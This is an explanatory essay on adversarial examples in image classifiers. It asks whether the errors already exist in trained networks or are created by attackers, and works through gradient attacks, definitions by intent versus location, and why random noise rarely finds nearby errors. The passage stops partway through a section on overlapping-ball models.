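# Do adversarial examples already exist in trained neural networks, or do attackers create them?

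## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning system misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from a correctly classified input with the same true label. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an image-recognition network labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers have since found comparable inputs for systems that transcribe speech, classify video and detect malicious software. Some researchers write as if these inputs already exist once training ends, others write as if an attacker creates them, and many do both in the same paper.

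### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in many experiments in this field, contains 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each is stored as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, which makes 3,072 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, including pictures nobody has ever taken, and most of them look like television static. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 (researchers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1), so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits.

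A classifier is a function that assigns each point in this space one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, a large collection of internal numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answers on labelled examples. The weights stay fixed after training.

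The labels divide the space into regions. The decision boundary is where two labels tie for first place, and an image that crosses it gets a new label. The change that carries an image from one point to another is called a perturbation, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the three usual norms. The 0-norm counts how many values change. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many values each change a little. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can therefore change all 3,072 values in an image, as long as none moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

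### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and that the classifier computes a single score,

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

A positive score means label A, and a negative score means label B. The decision boundary is the straight line where the score is zero. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the label is A. How far must the point move for the label to change to B?

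For a linear classifier the answer has an exact formula, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as the building block of an attack on networks. Write w for the list of coefficients, here (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by that length, 5/5 = 1, and the shortest step that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖² = −5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8).

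Adding this step to (2, 1) gives (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

The direction of the step comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the score rises as each input value rises. Here the score rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and by 4 for each unit of x₂, so the gradient is (3, 4), the same as w. A step (d₁, d₂) changes the score by 3d₁ + 4d₂. Of all the steps of a given length, the one that points straight against the gradient lowers the score most. Four steps of length 1 from the point (2, 1) show how much the direction matters:

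| Step | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8), straight against the gradient | −5 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −4 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the gradient | 0 | 5 |

Only the first step reaches the boundary. It ends exactly where the labels tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors make such steps 2% longer. Here, that changes the score to −0.1 and the label to B.

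The smallest change that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. Under the infinity norm, it lowers both values by 5/7, or about 0.71, since 3 × 5/7 + 4 × 5/7 = 5. The formula does not determine whether the new point is an adversarial example. It is one only if the correct label just across the boundary is still A and a distance of 1 counts as small. Both are judgments about the task that someone has to make independently of the classifier.

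### From a straight line to a network

The gradient of a neural network's score differs from point to point, but software can compute it quickly at any given point, using the same procedure that supplies the gradients for training. An attack uses these gradients to search for an adversarial example. A typical attack changes the image to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images.

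*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step puts the image outside the permitted distance, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the step from the worked example, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and repeats until the label changes.

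None of these searches is guaranteed to find the shortest route, so an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. This bound can be loose, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests on GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, show. The perturbations that DeepFool found were on average 0.19% as long as the image itself, when the image is also treated as an arrow from the origin. With the one-step method, the figure was 4.7%, about 25 times as large, even though the boundary was the same.

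The same caution applies to robust accuracy, the standard measure of a network's resistance to attack. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. Nobody can try every perturbation, so evaluators run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that count is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack may be found later. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their study classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 limit.

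The main countermeasure, adversarial training, brings the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ).

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image with correct label y, S for the set of permitted perturbations and L for the loss. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice the algorithm attacks the current network, trains it on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats. This makes networks considerably more resistant to attack, though far from immune.

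### How the question arose

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to a later history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), they wanted to interpret what deep networks learn, rather than study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label the network gave it, expecting the background or the object's shape to change. The changes they found were almost invisible.

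Their starting point was an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to question. A network that recognises objects well in new photographs should surely also cope with tiny alterations to a photograph it already gets right, because a tiny alteration does not turn a bus into a bird. To test this they took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and posed the following problem, in which f(x) is now the label that the network gives to x:

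minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

In words: find the shortest perturbation r, by Euclidean length, such that the network gives the altered image the label l and the altered image is still a valid image. The two-dimensional example above is a miniature of this problem, with one wrong label to choose from and no limits on the values. For a network the exact solution is hard to compute. Szegedy's group therefore replaced the strict demand for label l with a penalty and minimised

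c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises outputs far from the label l. The constant c sets their relative weight. For each image, the group used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine, and searched over values of c until the network assigned the label l to the solution. This would give the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a network's loss is not convex, so it gives an approximation.

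Szegedy and colleagues report that they found adversarial examples for every network and every sample they studied. They altered pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, had classified correctly, so that it labeled them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps available to a pixel value.

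"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes its finding in two ways. The introduction says that networks have "intrinsic blind spots", which suggests that the blind spots exist whether or not anyone looks for them. The abstract says that the perturbation "is found by maximizing the network's prediction error", which emphasizes a deliberate search. The two descriptions are compatible, since a search can find something that already exists, but a reader who emphasizes the second could reasonably ask how much the result depends on the search.

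Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) independently reached much the same method in the same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They worked on malware detection, where real attackers have a motive to fool the classifier. People had been fooling spam filters since at least 2004 by changing a few well-chosen words, starting with those to which a linear filter gave the most weight. Biggio's group extended the idea to any classifier with a computable gradient. Their attack lowers the "malicious" score as far as possible within a fixed limit on how much the input may change, rather than looking for the smallest change that flips the label. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, it made a classifier read a "3" as a "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. They also tested PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but can hardly remove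 any without corrupting the file. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious PDFs past a linear detector almost every time.

### The dispute

Researchers still describe adversarial examples both as things attackers create and as things that already exist, often in the same text. Serban and his co-authors describe them as inputs "intentionally designed" to resemble ordinary data and cause an error. Mądry and colleagues mention findings that the existence of attacks may be an "inherent weakness" of deep learning. In the 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, the adversary's goal is to "generate" adversarial examples, but the researchers who fooled spam filters in 2004 "demonstrated the existence" of them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) calls an adversarial example the result of a "well-crafted" perturbation,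 then says a few lines later that such examples "exist" at very small distances.

One view holds that the errors are already in the classifier. When training ends, it already gives the wrong label to some points close to correctly classified images, and an attacker finds these points rather than creating them. Another view holds that the attacker makes the adversarial example by choosing a network, an image and a measure of distance, then running an optimisation against that particular network to produce a picture that no camera would have taken. People who agree that the errors come first may still disagree about whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space, the way networks learn, or the data they learn from. Salvatore and colleagues, writing more than twelve years after the discovery of adversarial examples, still call the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious".

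## In what sense does an adversarial example exist before anyone looks for it?

A trained network is a function, and a function has a value for each input whether or not anyone computes it. This is the central premise of the argument that adversarial examples already exist when training ends.

1. After training, the weights stay fixed.
2. With fixed weights, the network gives every admissible input exactly one label.
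3. The right label for an input does not depend on who presents it.
4. The weights and the right labels therefore settle which inputs are errors before any search begins.

A table listing every possible CIFAR-10 image, with the network's label and the correct label beside each, would be too large to store, but the network's weights already determine every label in its column. An attack is a quick way to find a row whose image is close to a given photograph and whose two labels differ. The attack adds no rows and changes no entries, so the adversarial example was in the table before anyone looked for it.

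### Do the weights stay fixed?

In most research they do, by stipulation. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, lay down the usual rules: the adversary may tamper with the input after training, but may change neither the trained model nor the data it learned from. (An attacker who poisons the training data or plants a backdoor does put errors into the network, and these rules exclude such attackers.)

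Some systems have no single fixed label for each input. A network that makes random choices as it runs might label the same picture "cat" in seven runs out of ten and "dog" in the other three. Its weights determine only the probability of each label. If the picture shows a cat, we can say in advance only that the network gets it wrong 30% of the time. Randomised smoothing, one of three kinds of defence that NIST considers resilient, labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The most probable label under noise is again a fixed function of the input, although an actual run only estimates it from a finite sample.

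It is harder to say that an error "already exists" in a system that keeps learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes online-learning models, which keep updating their parameters as new data arrive. For these models, the claim must specify a time, because an input that the system mislabels on Monday may get the right label on Tuesday. If the system also learns from the attacker's queries, the search can change which errors exist. A model that only remembers earlier inputs is an easier case, because the whole sequence can be treated as a single long input, and an error on that input can again be said to exist before anyone looks for it.

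### Which inputs count?

Whether an adversarial example exists can also depend on which inputs count as admissible. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish three choices: every point in the input space, only points that satisfy stated constraints, or only points drawn from some distribution of realistic data.

Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the famous panda was altered in the 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. The network labels the original and altered pandas differently as 32-bit inputs, but rounding both to the 256 steps of an ordinary image file makes them identical, so this particular adversarial example disappears.

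Network security has stricter constraints, because the altered numbers must still describe traffic that could occur. According to NIST, attacks borrowed from continuous data such as images often violate this constraint. In a physical attack, the attacker also can't set the network's input directly. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a fraudster who wants a postal service's software to misread a handwritten digit on a parcel. The fraudster can compute a suitable image but must then print it, and the ink, the angle and the camera all affect which numbers the network receives. The error exists at a point in the input space even if the printed parcel never produces that input.

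### Who decides the right label?

A network computes a label for each input, but the correct label has to come from outside the network. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) supplies it with a second function, a "ground-truth classifier" that represents how a human would label each input. This function returns 0 for inputs that are irrelevant or nonsensical. An altered input counts as an adversarial example only if this function gives it the same nonzero label as the original.

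In practice, researchers give each altered image the label of the original instead of asking people to label it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that the correct label for a corrupted image is always the label of the clean one.

Suppose each input is a single number. The correct label is A below 0.50 and B from 0.50 upwards, but the trained network switches from A to B at 0.51. An attacker may change an input by at most 0.02.

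| Move | Right label after the move | Inherited label | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.520 to 0.505 | B | B | A |
| 0.495 to 0.512 | B | A | B |
| 0.495 to 0.505 | B | A | A |

The move from 0.520 to 0.505 produces an error under both ways of scoring. The move from 0.495 to 0.512 changes the true answer, and the network gets the new answer right, but the convention counts it as a mistake. The move from 0.495 to 0.505 also changes the true answer, but here the network is wrong and the convention counts it as correct. For photographs, the convention is fairly safe when the permitted change is small, because moving each pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 does not turn a frog into a ship. It becomes less safe as the limit grows, or where there is no sharp line between the classes.

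Some inputs may have no true label. Freiesleben points out that experts can disagree about an input, or that it can be too unrealistic for any label to be correct, and he reserves the term "adversarial" for inputs that have a true label.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) raises a deeper doubt about the label in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, which connects adversarial examples with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about scientific reasoning. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from the observations alone which word to use in predicting the next one. Similarly, a network's training photographs fit the rule that people use to recognise a panda, but may equally fit a different rule that the network has learned. The two rules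 give different answers only on unusual inputs, and anyone who calls the network's answer there an error is taking the human rule as the standard. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts in deep learning, meaning patterns that arise from the way an instrument processes a signal, as lens flare does in a photograph. Without one, it is hard to know whether a network has responded to something real in the image that people cannot see.

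This affects whether "error" is the right word, but it does not make the answer depend on the attacker. If the standard is human judgment, that standard applied to the altered panda before anyone computed the picture. For some inputs, however, the right label does depend on who presents them. Freiesleben describes an applicant who obtains a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. If she overstated her salary instead, her form could contain exactly the same numbers as that of an honest applicant who does earn that much. Approval may be right for the honest applicant and wrong for her, so the numbers alone do not determine the right label. In recognising objects in pictures, where most of this research takes place, it is much safer to assume that the right label does not depend on who presents the input.

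### Why bare existence explains little

Even if the argument succeeds, it may prove too little, because any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and nearly identical inputs on either side of it get different labels.

Izza and Marques-Silva give an example that can be checked by hand. Their classifier has one input feature and five training points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. Standard software fits the rule

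label 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0, otherwise label 0.

This rule classifies all five points correctly. It switches labels at x ≈ 0.6946, so lowering the training point 0.7 by about 0.0054 flips its label. Their definition counts any change of label within the permitted distance, so this tiny and apparently perfect classifier has an adversarial example. They also define global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to have the same label. If the inputs can take any real value, no classifier with two labels can meet this requirement, however small ε is.

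Freiesleben answers that a change of label need not be a mistake. Even an image classifier that gives the right label to every input that has one would have boundaries between labels. An optimiser could start from a picture of a 3 and search for the closest picture the classifier labels 9, but the result would actually be a 9. So a perfect classifier has what Freiesleben calls counterfactuals, the nearest inputs with a different label, but no adversarial examples. In the five-point classifier, the training data doesn't determine the right label for 0.69, so it can't show whether the flip is an error.

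Freiesleben was responding in part to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), in which Browne and Swift argue that adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, might receive the counterfactual explanation that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to approval. Solving the same optimisation problem can produce either. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning, since an applicant understands what income is but a single pixel value means almost nothing to anybody. Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification is more useful here because it separates a harmless change of label from an error. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues still cite his view of adversarial examples as the misclassified subset of counterfactual explanations.

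The reply answers only half the objection, since all real classifiers make errors somewhere. Goodfellow reports a network that labelled roughly 70% of random-noise images as horses with high confidence. Those images are far from any photograph, but the panda example is puzzling because the misclassified image is so close to one the network classifies correctly.

Three quantities therefore need explaining. Ford and colleagues write E for the error set, meaning all the inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, and d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest of them. The first quantity is d(x, E) for a given image, and the second is the share of images for which it exceeds some limit ε. The third is the chance that a randomly corrupted copy of an image lands in E, which reflects how much space the errors take up. Two networks can both have errors and still differ greatly on each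 of these measures.

### Definitions by intent and definitions by location

Part of the dispute comes from the term itself. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that the literature has no consistent definition. They adopt one from Goodfellow and others, which requires that an attacker "intentionally designed" the input to cause a mistake. For them, the input need not have any special property, as long as an adversary supplied it. The EU's AI Act similarly describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" in its text on high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know, also requires that someone "specifically crafted" the input.

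Ford and colleagues instead define adversarial examples by location. They first describe them as maliciously constructed inputs, but in their formal section they say the term will always mean errors near a clean image. Justin Gilmer is an author of both this paper and the one whose definition requires an adversary. Freiesleben also defines the term by location, and argues that a proper definition should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions".

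NIST's glossary falls somewhere between the two, defining an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. The definition mentions that the input was changed but not anyone's motive for changing it, although the body of the document treats such attacks as "deliberate interference".

The following case shows how these definitions differ. An attacker starts from a photograph of a frog and computes a slightly altered image that the network labels "truck". Separately, a camera photographs a real frog and, because of dust on the lens and electrical noise in the sensor, happens to record exactly the same 3,072 pixel values. The network does the same arithmetic on both images and labels both "truck".

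| Source | What makes an input adversarial | Array from the attack | Same array by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Someone designed it to cause a mistake | Yes | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | An attacker intentionally designed it to cause a mistake | Yes | No |
| NIST (glossary) | It is a modified test sample that causes a failure | Yes | Only if dust and noise count as modification |
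| Ford and colleagues | It is an error close to a clean image | Yes | Yes |
| Freiesleben | It is misclassified and lies within ε of an input with a different label | Yes | Yes |

The coincidence is extremely unlikely. Goodfellow says that adversarial examples hardly ever occur naturally, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. But how rarely the array turns up has no bearing on what the network does with it. People who define the term by intent can accept every fact about the accidental frog and still not call it adversarial, so to that extent the disagreement is about a word.

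The word can have legal consequences. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 15 treats unintentional failures as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. The accidental frog would come under the robustness rule, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while the attacker's frog would come under the cybersecurity rule, which requires only that they be "resilient". The wording is stricter for accidents, perhaps because providers have more control over them. Nolte and colleagues call the split artificial, since the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both kinds of cause.

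An input can also be adversarial by intent without being adversarial by location. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. These inputs are adversarial by intent, but a heavily cropped page may be too far from the original, by any of the usual norms, to be adversarial by location.

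Defining adversarial examples by location also has an awkward consequence, which *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out. Suppose that a network misclassifies an ordinary test photograph but correctly classifies a nearby image of the same thing. If closeness and error are all that matter, the unaltered photograph is an adversarial example relative to its neighbour. "Adversarial" then describes a relation between two points, so an image can be adversarial without anyone having altered it. This consequence is worth accepting when the question is what exists in a trained network, because a definition by intent would settle that question before anyone had examined a network.

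### Vulnerability and exploit

Computer security distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, from an exploit, which is the input or procedure that takes advantage of it. A program that fails to check the length of what users type has a vulnerability from the day it ships. Attackers write the text that exploits it later, and doing so may take great skill. The definition of a vulnerability that Nolte and colleagues quote from the US catalogue of known software flaws requires a weakness that "can be exploited", so a vulnerability can exist before anyone exploits it.

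In this analogy, the errors near a photograph are the vulnerability, and the altered picture on the attacker's computer is the exploit. This explains much of the apparent contradiction in the literature, which describes adversarial examples both as generated by attackers and as existing beforehand. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if hand-written rules replaced the AI model. The answer depends on the system, and finding it requires no actual attack.

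The analogy has limits because an exploit against a classifier is itself an input, so the existence argument applies to it as well. The weights determined how the network would classify the altered panda image before anyone computed that image. In this sense every possible picture exists in advance, just as every unwritten poem exists as a possible string of letters. The attacker creates only a copy of the picture, such as a file or a printed sheet. Freiesleben calls the list of numbers that encodes the picture an "adversarial" and reserves "adversarial example" for a depiction of it, so in his terms only the adversarial exists before the search.

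Not every nearby error is a weakness that an attacker would care about. Gilmer and colleagues consider someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade software that detects copies. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a refilmed television screen, so the change does not have to be invisible.

Software vulnerabilities often come from a programmer's mistake, but Nolte and colleagues observe that the attacks listed in the AI Act are designed to exploit the default properties of a model that is working properly. Calling nearby errors a vulnerability implies that they existed before the attack, but doesn't explain how they arose.

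### Five claims

The statement that adversarial examples already exist can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Errors exist in a fixed network, close to inputs that it classifies correctly.** A single example found by any method proves this for the network in question, provided that the altered input keeps its true label. Szegedy's group found such examples for every network they studied.
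2. **Such errors are unavoidable for any classifier.** This covers classifiers that nobody has built, so no number of successful attacks can prove it. It takes a theorem, and the theorem needs assumptions about the data and the task, because Freiesleben's perfect classifier shows that logic alone does not force errors on anyone.
3. **Training causes them.** To test this, researchers can keep the data the same and change how the network learns.
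4. **The data cause them.** Here the comparison runs the other way, with the same learning procedure and different data. Both causes may operate together, and a procedure may produce errors only with certain kinds of data.
5. **They occur without an attacker.** This is a claim about how often cameras, weather and ordinary use produce inputs in the error set. An error can sit beside a photograph for as long as a network is in service without any camera ever recording it.

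## Why does random noise miss errors that lie so close?

One experiment by Szegedy and colleagues seems to be evidence against the view that errors already surround every image. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, scaled from 0 to 1. Optimised distortions with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per value reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. They also tried Gaussian noise, which changes every value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the optimised distortions, and made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%.

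In the same study, random noise caused far fewer errors than optimised distortions even when the two were about the same size. Three small networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of unaltered test digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while distortions optimised against each network raised it to 100%.

Every digit has a wrong answer close by, yet random noise many times larger than the distance to it often fails to reach one. A perfectly flat decision boundary produces this pattern, so explaining it doesn't require the low-probability "pockets" that Szegedy's group suggested random sampling rarely hits. Nor is the pattern a reason to doubt that the errors existed before the optimiser searched for them.

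### A flat boundary in many dimensions

The earlier two-dimensional classifier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has its boundary at distance 1 from the point (2, 1), where the score is 5. If we add independent Gaussian noise z₁ and z₂ to the two values, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score changes by 3z₁ + 4z₂, and the label changes only if the score falls by more than 5. Dividing this change by 5, the length of the vector (3, 4), gives 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, the distance the point moves at right angles to the boundary. This sum is also Gaussian, and its standard deviation is again 0.5 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The point therefore crosses only if it moves more than two standard deviations toward the boundary, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

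Now suppose the input has 3,070 more values that don't affect the classifier's score. Adding noise to them increases the length of the whole perturbation from about 0.7 to about 27.7, but the error rate is still 2.3% and the boundary is still at distance 1. The same argument applies to a real classifier, which uses many pixels, because we can rotate the axes until one points straight at the boundary, and Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction.

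In general, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each value and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, so that Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Assume, as Ford and colleagues do, that noise never changes the right label. Then μ = Φ(−distance/σ), and so

boundary distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

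This formula does not include the number of dimensions, d, but the typical length of the noise, about σ√d, grows with it. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 away from the original, closer than the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the error.

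The same formula gives the chance that a single noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image crosses a flat boundary, for noise of various lengths:

| Typical noise length, as a multiple of the boundary distance | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10⁶⁶⁹ |
| 5 | about 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 10 | about 1 in 67 million |
| 20 | 0.28% |
| 50 | 13% |

The errors in this example fill the far side of the boundary, which is half of the input space. Random noise misses them because almost all of its length is in directions parallel to the boundary.

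By this measure, the noise in the MNIST experiment caused many errors. A distortion of 0.06 per value over 784 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. A single flat boundary at that distance would flip only about 5% of copies under noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the networks got 49% wrong. Each digit has nine wrong labels, with a boundary for each, and noise this strong moves the copies far enough that a boundary does not have to be even roughly flat there.

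### Checking the formula on trained networks

Trained networks have curved boundaries, so the half-space formula might fail for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They included ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent and compared its distance with the one the formula gives. Most results were close to the formula's distance for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often these networks fail in noise.

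The half-space model's predictions agree only approximately with the attack's results. In one CIFAR-10 case, the model predicted an error at distance 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. The reported noise error rate for this image, 0.21%, would put the error at 0.115 under the model's formula, whereas 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. The attack's error is farther away than either distance. The gap may mean that the boundary curves away from the image, or only that the attack missed a closer error.

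For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the nearest error found was instead much closer than predicted. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aiming for that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies. Unless the network labels noisy pandas "indri" about that often, the indri region must be much narrower than a half-space, and something like Szegedy's pockets may describe it better.

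Adversarially trained networks fit the formula worst. On CIFAR-10, the errors nearest to such a network's images were farther away than the formula predicts from its error rate in noise. On MNIST, adversarial training made a network more resistant to small perturbations but less resistant to noise. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that MNIST allows, in which the network learns to threshold the pixel values so that small changes have no effect. The formula therefore describes what ordinary training tends to produce, and it doesn't hold for all networks.

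### From one random direction to all of them

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies the range between random noise and a full attack. In its setup, m directions are chosen at random, and the attacker can combine only those. The attacker can only move back and forth along one random line when m = 1, but can move in any direction when m = d, the number of input dimensions. For values of m in between, the perturbation is partly random and partly adversarial.

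If an attacker can change an image only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest change that reaches a flat boundary is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. To see why, consider an arrow of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. The squares of its components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are chosen at random, m of them capture m/d of that total on average, so the part of the arrow within the subspace has a length of about √(m/d). Moving one unit within the subspace therefore brings the image at most about √(m/d) units closer to the boundary, and the attacker must move about √(d/m) times as far to reach it.

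On CIFAR-10, a perturbation in a single random direction has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest perturbation to cause an error, although this factor varies widely between directions. The factor falls quickly as m grows. With m = 0.01d, or about 31 of the 3,072 dimensions, it is only 10, so an attacker who gives up 99% of the dimensions can still cause an error with a change that may be too small to see.

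For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues need a condition. At each point on the boundary between two labels, imagine the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, taken over all points and both sides, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The square-root law holds, up to modest constants and with high probability, if

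κ × boundary distance ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is a correction that approaches 1 as m grows. This has to be true of the boundary with every wrong label that comes close enough to matter. If we treat ζ as 1, the case m = 0.01d requires each of those balls to have a radius at least 500 times the boundary distance. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10 the requirement is more than 15,000 times, so the guarantee is most demanding exactly where the noise is purely random.

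The law's predictions were close when Fawzi and colleagues tested them on two small networks, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones for ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each network and random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the full number of dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. Individual results varied more in the smallest subspaces, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight.

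This is good evidence for the square-root law, but less direct for the curvature condition. The group thought κ too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead. These were nearly flat except where the regions of several labels met. However, each slice contained one random direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) has since reported markedly more curvature in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones.

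The chosen directions need not look like noise. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only changes that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. This left the attacker with one dimension for every 228 in the image. The network labelled the result "pineapple", though the picture looked the same as the original. If these word patterns acted like random directions, the change needed would be about 15 times as long as the shortest change that alters the label.

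### Two overlapping balls

The square-root law concerns one image at a time. For a classifier's data as a whole, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, constructed a simple model that is right about nearly all its data, vulnerable at nearly every point and stable under random noise.

A simple example uses two balls of radius 1 in d dimensions. One is centred a short distance a to the left of a flat boundary, and the other is centred the same distance to the right. Points from the left ball have label 0, and points from the right ball have label 1. The classifier labels each point only by which side of the boundary it is on. In two or three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely when a is small, so the classifier would do little better than random guessing.

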